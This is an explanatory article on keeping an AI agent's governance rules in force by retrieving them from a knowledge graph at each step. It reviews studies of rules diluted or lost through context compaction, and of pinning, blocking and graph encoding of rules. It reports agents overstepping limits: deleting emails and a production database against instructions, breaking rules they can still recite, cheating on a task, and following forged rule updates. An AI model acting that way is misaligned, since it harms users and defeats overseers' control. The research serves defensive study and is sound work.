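# Retrieving governance rules from a knowledge graph at each step of an AI agent's work

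## What an agent workflow, a governance rule and a knowledge graph are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, usually through other software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies, and they have governance rules for how this work must be done. They usually write those rules into the agent's instructions before it starts. Alternatively, they can keep the rules in a searchable store. Just before the agent takes each action, software looks up the rules that apply to it and shows them to the model with a record of the work so far. The store can be a knowledge graph, which holds facts as items joined by labelled links. Software can then find a rule by following the links from an action to whatever governs it.

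Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent to place an order for 12,000 euros. The company buys only from vendors on an approved list. Until the end of February, it also required a manager's approval for any order above 15,000 euros. On 1 March it replaced that rule with one that requires approval above 10,000 euros. The agent starts work after 1 March, so this order needs a manager's approval. An agent that works from the old rule will place the order without asking anyone, and the order itself will not show the mistake.

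### Agents, steps and tool calls

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, so the term doesn't cover the purchasing agent, which is a single agent.

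Unlike older automation, an agent doesn't follow a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The model chooses the actions, their order and their number as it goes, so two runs of the same task can differ, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Organisations still tend to have a procedure in mind, which is called a workflow. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agent Workflow*, describe the common practice of drawing a workflow as a directed graph, in which nodes are decision points and arrows show order or dependence. The workflow for the purchase might be to choose a vendor, check the approved list, get approval and place the order. The agent has some freedom within the workflow and may also depart from it.

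A tool is an operation that outside software offers to the model, such as a database query or an order form. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. The application, not the model, then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. Ordinary software can normally inspect or refuse the call before the operation runs. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the customer's software usually learns of the call only afterwards.

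A step is one round of this process. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as follows. At step $t$, the model receives a history $h_t$, which contains the user's request, general instructions, a policy document $P$, and all the earlier reasoning, actions and results. From this history it produces new reasoning and a new action, $(r_t, a_t) = \mathrm{LLM}(h_t)$. A tool function $g$ runs the action and returns an observation, $o_t = g(a_t)$. The new reasoning, action and observation are added to the history, and the next step begins.

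A model's context is the text available to it when it chooses an action. Context has a size limit, and when a long task reaches it, the software around the model replaces the older conversation with a short summary, a practice called compaction. Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. For example, the summary could leave out a manager's approval from forty steps earlier.

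### Rules, and three places to keep them

A governance rule is a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do, made by the people responsible for it. Engineers often say "policy" instead, but that word has several meanings. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) points out that practitioners use it for privacy law, access permissions, business logic and standards of behaviour, and that in reinforcement learning it can mean a trained model. A law is too coarse to serve as a rule directly, so someone first has to break it down into requirements that a machine can enforce. Even then, some requirements are strict and others are fuzzy. "Orders above 10,000 euros need a manager's approval" is strict because a program can compare two numbers. "Keep a polite, businesslike tone" is fuzzy because a person or another model has to judge it.

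Some rules also create duties for later, such as filing the invoice once an order has gone out. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes AgenticRei, a system that registers such a duty when an action triggers it, before the agent gets the action's result.

A company can put a rule into the model through training. Liu and colleagues train models to behave the same way when the context contains only a policy's identifier as when it contains the whole document, which saves a lot of space. But a rule in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is awkward to replace. On 1 March the company would have to retrain the model or add an instruction that overrides what it has learned. The company would also still need lookup, since Liu and colleagues expect a routing or retrieval system to supply the right identifier.

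The starting instructions are the more familiar place for a governance rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md when a session begins. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the software keeps a copy of the main file for the whole session and rereads the file only after compaction. An edit on 1 March would therefore apply to every new session immediately, but a session already under way could keep using the 15,000-euro threshold until compaction. An agent also tends to follow instructions from the start of a session less reliably as the context grows.

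The remaining option is a store outside the model, which software reads during the work. Claude Code also has a simple version of this, in which a rule can list file paths and loads only when the agent touches a matching file. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, proposes a more elaborate version for software companies, in which procedures and constraints are kept in small linked units and the agent follows the links as it works. With an outside store, the purchasing company changes its records once, on 1 March. Every later lookup can then return the new figure, provided it finds the right entry, which is much of the difficulty of the method.

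### What a knowledge graph holds

People disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) uses an inclusive definition, in which a knowledge graph is a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes that represent things of interest and edges that represent relations between them. One edge can express "Santiago is the capital of Chile". "All capitals are cities" describes a whole class, so it needs something more expressive, such as an ontology, which lists the types of node and link that the graph may use and the logical relations between them. Software can then combine the two statements to derive that Santiago is a city, although nobody entered that fact.

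A small graph for the purchase might contain these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Old approval rule | applies to | placing an order |
| New approval rule | applies to | placing an order |
| New approval rule | requires | manager's approval |
| New approval rule | has threshold | 10,000 euros |
| New approval rule | in force from | 1 March |
| New approval rule | supersedes | old approval rule |
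| Approved-vendor rule | applies to | placing an order |
| The vendor | appears on | approved-vendor list |

A query can start at "placing an order", follow the "applies to" links back to three rules, and drop the old approval rule because another rule in force supersedes it. A search by wording would probably return both the old and new approval rules, because they differ in little more than one number.

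The ontology lets a rule cover actions that aren't linked to it directly. If the ontology classes placing an order as a kind of spending commitment, any rule on spending commitments also covers placing an order. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents, uses this kind of inheritance so that one constraint covers every tool that performs the same sort of action, whatever the tool's name.

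A spreadsheet with a column of dates would work just as well for three rules. A graph becomes worth using when a company has hundreds of rules that refer to roles, types of action, exceptions and one another.

### The cycle

Retrieval at each step replaces the fixed document $P$ in Liu and colleagues' description of a step with $P_t$, a selection that software makes for step $t$. The model also receives a state record, which is kept outside the model and describes what the agent has done and what remains open. The model mainly chooses the action, and other software can do the rest.

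1. Describe the coming step. The inputs are the task, the state record and, if the model has already proposed an action, that proposal. The output is a short structured description: place an order, 12,000 euros, this vendor, today's date.
2. Query the graph. The description goes in and a set of rules comes out, here the new approval rule and the approved-vendor rule. This selection is what "retrieval" refers to.
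3. Inject the rules and the state. The software writes both into the model's context. The model can now see that orders above 10,000 euros need a manager's approval, that the vendor is on the list, and that no approval exists yet. (Prompt injection is something else: an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads.)
4. Let the model act. The context goes in and a tool call comes out. A model that follows the rules will ask the manager for approval at this point and leave the order for later.
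5. Check the result. The tool's answer goes in, and either a verified fact or a failure comes out. The manager's reply should come from the approval system, name this order and cover 12,000 euros. A sentence in which the model reports that it has approval is not enough.
6. Record it. The verified fact goes in and an updated state record comes out, with the approval, the amount, the order and the time.

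The cycle then repeats. The next step is again to place the order, and the query returns the same two rules, but the state record now contains an approval, so the agent can go ahead.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for a supermarket supply chain. Its rules closely resemble the purchasing company's. A person must approve orders above 10,000 dollars, and agents may contact only suppliers in a verified registry. The agent forms an intention, retrieves the rules, reasons in writing about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, revises the action or hands the decision to a person. The system logs the reasoning. The rules are stored in a versioned file in JSON, a structured text format, so the cycle doesn't require a graph.

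In their design, retrieval comes after the agent has formed its intention. In the implementation, a component fetches the rules before each call to the model, using the agent's identity, the workflow and current conditions, when the model may not have chosen an action yet. Any such system must therefore either retrieve enough rules to cover whatever the model might choose, or let the model propose an action and retrieve the rules for it before the action runs.

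Injecting rules into the model's context is only advisory, because the model can still ignore them. Baracaldo calls reliance on this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. A blocking system checks tool calls and stops those that break a rule. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish the two by whether an action can run without passing the check. Claude Code supports both through hooks, which are small programs that run at set moments. Anthropic's guide to hooks shows how one can add text to the model's context, or refuse a tool call and return the reason.

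### Why the order of steps matters

The company forbids the agent to place the 12,000-euro order before the manager approves it, and allows it afterwards. The tool call can be identical in both cases, so inspecting the call alone can't distinguish them. In a higher-stakes example from Kaptein and colleagues, reading a database is harmless, but emailing an outside address straight afterwards may leak confidential data. Ordinary access permissions don't solve this, because the agent may have good reasons to hold both. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define each rule as a function of both the proposed action and the path so far.

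Earlier events can remove a permission as well as grant one. Say the manager approves 12,000 euros and the vendor then raises the price to 14,000. The approval is genuine, but it doesn't cover the new order. In Xiong and colleagues' vocabulary, an action can require, establish, invalidate or observe a state. In this example, placing the order requires an approval, which the manager's decision establishes and accepting the higher price invalidates. Looking up the vendor list observes whether the vendor is on it.

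SecureGARD then classifies each proposed action as ready, waiting or forbidden. The order without an approval is waiting, since the agent can still get one. An action outside the limits set by the user's request is forbidden. A system that could only allow or forbid actions would have to reject a purchase that lacked only an approval, or allow it without one.

Kaptein and colleagues think most such rules can be applied without the whole history, using a handful of values updated after each step, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has approved. For the purchase, the record of these values needs to include the vendor's status, the approved amount, and which manager approved which order. The record has to be stored outside the model, because compaction may drop the part of the conversation that contains the approval. Xiong and colleagues also keep the model's reasoning and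 any untrusted free text out of their record, so an agent can't gain an approval by writing that it has one.

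## Why rules stated once at the start lose their hold

The purchasing company could skip the lookup and give the agent its approval rule once, at the start. Over a long task, the rule can then lose its hold in two ways. It can stay in the context but influence the model less as other text piles up, which researchers call dilution. It can also be deleted, when compaction leaves it out of the summary and the model no longer sees it. A reminder may be enough to fix dilution, but a deleted rule has to be restored from a copy kept somewhere else.

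### Dilution

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured dilution in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each trial was a scripted session in which the model helped debug a web application. At the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, of which three were requirements (such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response) and five were prohibitions (such as never using bullet points). The user then kept telling the model to continue. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

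The script ran in three versions, or arms. One added nothing to the conversation. Another added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all (a token is a word or part of one). The third added descriptions that were about as long but dealt only with routine monitoring, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

Gamage has rule-by-rule results for four models. Without any added text, they obeyed the ban on bullet points in these percentages of reports:

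| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in 100% of the same reports. Anyone monitoring the agent by looking for that number would have seen nothing wrong. Gemma 4 31B was unaffected, with two violations in 363 trials across both arms, and Gamage could not establish why.

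Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist only partly fits the data. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, but all four models followed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time at every depth. And Qwen 3.5 met one of the requirements, to end each response with a fixed tag, in fewer than half of its reports. Bullet points are a natural format for a long incident report, so the bullet-point ban may have faded most because it went most against the models' habits.

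The formatting rules are also stand-ins for security rules. Gamage chose them because a program can check exactly whether they are followed, and argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames". Whether models stop following security rules at the same rate is untested.

Gamage's explanation is that a model divides its attention over everything in its context, so a policy file from turn 2 gets a smaller share as the session grows. This remains a hypothesis, since commercial services don't reveal how a model's attention is distributed. The amount of text predicted failures, and the number of turns added nothing to the prediction. But length can't be the only cause, because the neutral padding did much less harm than the cloud-tool descriptions in the two models that received it. Gamage's design also can't exclude the possibility that models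 imitate their own earlier output. Each report with an incident number or bullet points gives the model an example to follow.

From these results Gamage derives a "Safe Turn Depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. If $t_k$ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, $t_{k+1}$ is the next tested turn, and $C$ is the compliance rate, then

$$\mathrm{STD} = t_k + \frac{C(t_k) - 0.5}{C(t_k) - C(t_{k+1})}\,(t_{k+1} - t_k)$$

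With the cloud-tool descriptions added, Mistral obeyed the bullet-point ban in 53% of reports at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, so its compliance is estimated to cross 50% at about turn 10.6. The figure for Qwen is turn 7.1, but this fits only the runs without added text. With the tool descriptions, Qwen's compliance was already down to 10% at turn 5. Calling the 50% point "safe" overstates its reliability, since the model breaks the rule half the time there. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for Mistral from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7.

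Gamage recommends re-injecting prohibitions before the model reaches this depth, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. Gamage also writes that re-injection restores compliance, but the study did not test this, because none of its three arms re-injected anything.

*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, offers some indirect support. When the user set a single rule in the first turn, average accuracy dropped 26% by turn 50. When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then often fell faster than before. This suggests that models follow recent rules better, though a new rule isn't quite the same as a repeated one.

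The decline also occurs outside the laboratory. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined a conversational agent used in a randomised trial and instructed to keep its replies to two sentences. The share of replies within the limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn. People who talk for that long may also ask for different things, so dilution is only one possible cause.

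### Rules a model can recite but doesn't follow

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked whether a model that breaks an old rule has lost track of it. In their conversations, a user sets a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions without repeating it. After 3 to 12 turns, Zhu and Yuan split the conversation into two copies. The user asks the next question in one copy and asks the model to list its current rules in the other, so the request for the list can't remind the model of the rule before it answers the question.

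Across seven models, 79 of 875 answers failed. In 70 of the 79 cases, the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures. The average success rate fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, so dilution over a dozen turns was slight in most of these models.

The 88.6% needs careful interpretation because an answer also counted as a failure if it kept the rule but did the user's immediate task badly. Zhu and Yuan later scored the two separately on 70 answers. Of the 30 that failed overall, 17 had kept the rule. A follow-up with the other six models avoided this problem by using a program that checked only the rule. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 cases and could recite it in all seven. Five of the seven involved counting something within the answer, which may be hard for models however long the conversation is.

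Restating the rule after a failure fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases and in 67% to 100% of cases for the other models that had failed. Zhu and Yuan also tried a stronger method, in which software repeats the rule at every turn, rewrites it as a condition that a program can check, and has the model try again if its answer fails. For Gemini at turn 12, a reminder alone raised the success rate from 54% to 66%, and the full method raised it to 78%. The repeated rule has to be current, because when the software kept repeating a rule that the user had changed or withdrawn, models followed the old version in 26 of 35 cases.

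A purchasing agent could have the approval rule in its context, be able to quote it, and still place an order without approval. This is a reason to check the tool call as well as inject the rule.

### Deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, asked an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue reported that it tried to delete emails anyway, despite repeated commands to stop. The software developer Simon Willison quotes her as explaining that the inbox was so large it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

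Wang, Zhang and colleagues staged a similar session 100 times in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Before compaction, the agent never deleted an email. After compaction, the user sent a message that didn't authorise anything, such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

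In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, in 1,323 episodes under several conditions. An episode begins with a rule, for example that the agent may not spend more than 100 dollars. Routine work follows, and then the user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks the rule. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rate after compaction varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none.

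The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped it. These figures include some runs with hostile text in the context, but a smaller check on 81 compaction episodes gave nearly the same rates, 0% and 40%. Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions gave similar results. The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37%. It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived.

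Sessions that need compaction are also long, so Chen had to separate the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of length. GLM-5.1 committed no violations with a full 5,900-token history that included the rule. Its violation rate was 60% with a summary that omitted the rule, and zero when the rule was added back to the same summary. Deletion therefore caused the violations in Chen's experiment, but dilution could still weaken rules in longer sessions, such as Gamage's trials, which ran to about 35,000 tokens.

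Chen also let one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of violations, with 15 episodes per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked robust when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen therefore attributes the failures to the summariser rather than the agent. That seems mostly right, but the agent clearly matters too, because Claude broke the rules about a third as often as DeepSeek did when given the same kind of DeepSeek summary.

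As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which was 78% after four rounds.

### Which rules disappear

Chen's tasks include five organisational rules, such as a spending limit or an approved region for deployments, and four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the organisational rules by 50 percentage points, and of the safety norms by only 6. The summaries may well have dropped both kinds, but developers train models to refuse the most harmful requests, so a model can follow a safety norm that is no longer in its context. Its training doesn't cover a company's own rule that spending above 10,000 euros needs a manager's approval. A test that covers only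 familiar safety norms would miss most of the problem.

How often a summary loses a rule depends heavily on the model and the setting. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, mostly with smaller open-weight models as summarisers, only 17% of the users' standing instructions survived on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. In one task, an agent must rebuild an existing program under rules that forbid copying, forbid internet access and require an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

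Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which 81% of the users' constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute this difference to summaries keeping what the agent needs to continue. An agent can also recover the requirements by rereading the files it has written, but a rule such as "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation.

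It is less clear that these losses caused misconduct in the experiments. When agents cheated on the rebuilding task, they started before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't explain why they began. Compaction had little effect on the task scores of the two models with the largest contexts, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a company that judged its agent by finished work could easily miss the loss of rules.

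### Where the rule sits in the context

Many agent frameworks leave the system message, a block of standing instructions from the developer, intact when they compact the rest of the conversation. Chen gave three models the same organisational rules through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a preserved system message. They rose by 50 points when it was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool.

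A company that controls the system prompt can therefore prevent deletion by putting its rules there. This doesn't prevent dilution. The two-sentence limit in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* was diluted even though it was in the system prompt. A rule that arrives partway through the work, in a document or a message, usually ends up in the part that compaction rewrites.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines policy-carriage integrity as a requirement on the text the model sees just before it acts. That text must contain every rule that applies, in a form that doesn't permit anything the original forbids, and with each rule still attached to the right person, object and condition. The requirement can be violated even when the text still contains something that looks like the rule. For example, "Delete artifacts only if verification succeeds" might become "clean up artifacts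 when appropriate", which permits much more, or an approval requirement for one vendor's order might end up attached to another's.

Santos-Grueiro tested how the placement of rules affects their survival by replaying the recorded histories of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, while shrinking the space available for the histories. Rules in protected positions survived at every setting. Rules stored as ordinary history mostly disappeared once space ran short, or survived only because the software didn't enforce the limit. In the OpenHands replays, one method of shortening the history removed the rules and another weakened them. The original recordings never came near their limits, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

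Santos-Grueiro's paper also contains a result that seems to conflict with Chen's. In 90 runs with five models, no model proposed a forbidden action, although the rule was missing or damaged in 20 of the runs. In Chen's experiment the user asks directly for something forbidden, while in Santos-Grueiro's the user makes a neutral request that the agent can complete safely. The tool descriptions in those 90 runs also hinted at the policy. A missing rule probably does most harm when the task itself leads towards the forbidden action, as when an agent's task is to place a 12,000-euro order.

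### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, in which the software around the model copies the rules into a separate buffer that compaction can't alter. After every compaction, the software puts the rules back into the context word for word and checks that they are still there. With pinning, violations fell to 0% in all seven models. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens or more. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

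Chen states two main limits. The software can only pin rules that someone has put into quotable words, so it can't protect unwritten expectations. And a model can't reliably distinguish a genuine update to a pinned rule from a forged one, because both reach it as text. In Chen's tests, forged updates raised violations from 0% to 17%, and labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override only reduced that to 10%. Real updates would have to come through a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate.

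Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea. A small model copies any standing instruction from each user message into a list, and the software attaches the list to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, it raised compliance from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. In their inbox experiment, however, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user restated the instruction straight after compaction.

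Pinning addresses deletion more directly than dilution. Chen's software restores the rules only when the context is compacted, and Salle and colleagues report that most agent software waits to compact until the context is 90% to 95% full. With a limit of a million tokens, hundreds of thousands of tokens could follow a pinned rule before the software repeats it. Injecting the rule at each step would keep it recent, although none of these experiments compares the two schedules.

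### When a short list is enough

These experiments support keeping a rule in the model's context when the model decides what to do. They don't show that the rule has to come from a knowledge graph. Chen's buffer and Wang and colleagues' list are plain text, and both work well. In one of Chen's tests, the relevant rule appeared among 15 irrelevant ones, and the models never broke it. A company with a dozen stable rules could pin them all in the context and do without a knowledge graph.

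Models have more trouble following longer lists of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once and asked for a short essay. By 80 rules, the share of essays that satisfied every rule had reached its lowest level. Most of the rules required or banned certain words, and all of them applied to the same essay, so this was a harsher test than a company handbook, where only a few lines apply to any one action.

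Space is the other constraint. Santos-Grueiro recommends checking that all the applicable rules fit before repeating them exactly, and stopping the agent if they don't. In 48 deliberately overloaded cases, repeating the applicable rules without the check left the model with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, the software stopped the agent in those 25 cases and let it proceed with a full set in the other 23. When the software was required to include every rule, applicable or not, it stopped the agent in all 48.

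A large rulebook therefore needs a way to select the rules for each action, and a poor selection can lose a rule just as compaction does. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that shows the model only selected parts of a conversation and keeps standing instructions in a separate store. Without that store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A standing rule often has little to do with the topic of the latest message, so a search by topic can easily miss it. A graph can instead link the rule to the kind of action it governs.

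## Writing rules as a graph

Suppose clause 4.2 of the purchasing company's handbook reads: "From 1 March, staff and agents must get a manager's approval before they commit more than 10,000 euros. This does not apply when they renew a contract that a manager has already approved." A person can act on this straight away, but before software can find the clause at the right moment, someone or a language model has to split it into parts and record how they connect.

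### The parts of a rule

| Part | What it records | In clause 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | whom the rule binds | staff and purchasing agents |
| Action | what the rule is about | committing funds |
| Condition | when the rule applies | the amount is above 10,000 euros |
| Force | whether it obliges, permits or forbids | obliges them to get approval first |
| Exception | which cases it leaves out | renewal of an approved contract |
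| Source | the passage it comes from | handbook, clause 4.2 |
| Rank | which rules it outranks | rules that a single team sets for itself |
| Validity | when it is in force | from 1 March, with no end date |

The clause doesn't state a rank, so whoever builds the graph has to work out the rank from who issued the handbook. The source lets a person compare the entry with the original, and lets software show the model the exact wording. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) built graphs from three documents on AI risk, including the EU's AI Act. Their system stores a pointer to the original passage with every item, and gives the model that passage along with the item.

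Most of this vocabulary is older than language models. In 2003, two research projects, KAoS and Rei, described the permissions and duties of software agents in ontologies. For KAoS, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, distinguish authorizations, which permit or forbid an action, from obligations, which require an action or waive the requirement. Each policy also has a priority number and the time of its last update. Rei, which Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, designed for networks of mobile devices, has rights, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (waivers of an existing obligation). In Rei, a ban on students using the faculty printer looks like this:

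```
has(Variable, prohibition(useFacultyPrinter, student(Variable, 'UMBC')))
```

The variable stands for anyone who meets the condition, so the rule binds a role and nobody has to list the students.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, later standardised a language of this kind, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). The *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines permissions, prohibitions and duties, and links each to an action, the parties, and the thing acted on. Clause 4.2 could become a permission to commit funds that holds only once someone has fulfilled an attached duty to get approval. W3C designed ODRL to set rules for using digital content, such as who may play a film. A purchasing company would have to add its own actions in an extension, which W3C calls a profile.

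Chung, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCompliance*, use a more compact form for laws and contracts. Their system turns each requirement into a unit

$$u = \langle S_u, \Theta_u, \Pi_u, \kappa_u \rangle$$

where $S_u$ is the subject, $\Theta_u$ the condition, $\Pi_u$ the constraint (what the subject must, may or must not do) and $\kappa_u$ the context in which the unit applies. A field stays empty if the source has nothing to put in it. Definitions and entry-into-force dates get nodes of their own. Three types of link hold everything together: CONTAIN shows which provision sits inside which, DERIVES connects a provision to its units, and REFERS_TO records cross-references. The system also reads each item of a list together with the sentence that introduces it. Otherwise, an item under "the provider shall notify" would lose both the provider and the duty.

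### The purchasing rules written out

With one link per line, the company's rules might look like this:

```
new approval rule   binds           staff, purchasing agents
new approval rule   governs         commit funds
new approval rule   applies if      amount > 10,000 euros
new approval rule   requires first  manager's approval
new approval rule   in force from   1 March
new approval rule   source          handbook, clause 4.2
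new approval rule   issued by       finance department
new approval rule   supersedes      old approval rule
old approval rule   binds           staff, purchasing agents
old approval rule   governs         commit funds
renewal exception   exception to    new approval rule
renewal exception   applies if      action renews an approved contract
vendor rule         binds           purchasing agents
vendor rule         governs         place order
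vendor rule         forbids if      vendor is not on the approved list
place order         is a kind of    commit funds
sign lease          is a kind of    commit funds
```

Before the agent places its order on 5 March, software can run this query:

```
GIVEN   action = place order, actor = purchasing agent, date = 5 March
FIND    every rule R
WHERE   R governs the action, or something the action is a kind of
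AND     R binds the actor
AND     R is in force on the date
AND     no rule in force supersedes R
RETURN  R, its source, and every exception to R
```

The query finds the vendor rule at "place order". It then follows the "is a kind of" link up to "commit funds", where it finds both approval rules. It drops the old rule and returns the new one with its exception.

This query doesn't compare 12,000 with 10,000. Software can do that afterwards. Without the comparison, the query also returns the approval rule when the agent prepares an order for 9,800 euros, which is useful because a delivery charge could push that order over the threshold.

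### What the links add

A list of paragraphs could hold the same text but would lack the "is a kind of" links that extend the approval rule to orders and leases. ODRL has a similar link called includedIn. If "play" is included in "use", a policy that prohibits using a film also prohibits playing it.

The rule then depends on the ontology being right. If nobody has recorded that starting a paid software subscription commits funds, the query will miss the approval rule for subscriptions, and its result will look normal. If someone wrongly classes "request a quote" as a kind of "commit funds", the agent will need a manager's approval just to ask the price of something expensive.

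A graph also keeps an exception attached to its rule. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a regulation requires operators to delete controlled records within 24 hours. A separate paragraph exempts "Class R" records, which are defined elsewhere as records for regulatory audits. A search by similarity may return only the 24-hour rule, so deleting an audit record after 36 hours would look like a violation. With the exception and the definition, it is clear that the rule doesn't apply. GraphCompliance therefore retrieves candidate units by similarity, then follows their links to add the provisions they depend on.

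Chung and colleagues tested the whole system on three tasks: matching EU directives to the UK laws that implement them, recognising the disclosures that EU privacy law requires, and finding contract clauses that conflict. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Method | EU and UK laws | Privacy disclosures | Contract conflicts |
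|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval with GPT-5 | 0.744 | 0.612 | 0.698 |
| GraphRAG, a general graph method | 0.739 | 0.611 | 0.725 |
| GraphCompliance | 0.802 | 0.682 | 0.793 |

It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the links. GraphCompliance also trained a classifier on labelled examples from each task, while the two retrieval methods had only a prompt with one example. None of the tasks involved an agent that had to decide what to do next.

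### When two rules disagree

Uszok and colleagues list three ways in which two policies can conflict: one permits what the other forbids, one requires what the other waives, or one requires what the other forbids. Policies can conflict even when they name different actions. "Agents may place orders" conflicts with "nobody may commit funds during the audit", but software can detect this only if it has a record that placing an order commits funds. KAoS checks each pair of opposing policies for overlap between the classes of action they control.

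People usually settle such conflicts by preferring the rule that is more specific, more recent or from a higher authority. KAoS used a priority number and the time of the last update, and its designers planned to add authority and scope later. In Rei, policy-makers can state that one named rule or policy overrides another, as when federal policy overrides state policy. They can also decide that prohibitions always override permissions, or the reverse, for some group of people or actions.

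These principles can give different answers. Suppose the finance department exempted orders of replacement safety equipment up to 20,000 euros from approval in January. On 1 March the same department issued the general rule that requires approval above 10,000 euros. On 5 March an agent needs to order fire extinguishers for 12,000 euros. The January rule is more specific and allows the agent to order immediately, but the March rule is more recent and requires it to ask first. Authority doesn't resolve the conflict because both rules come from the same department.

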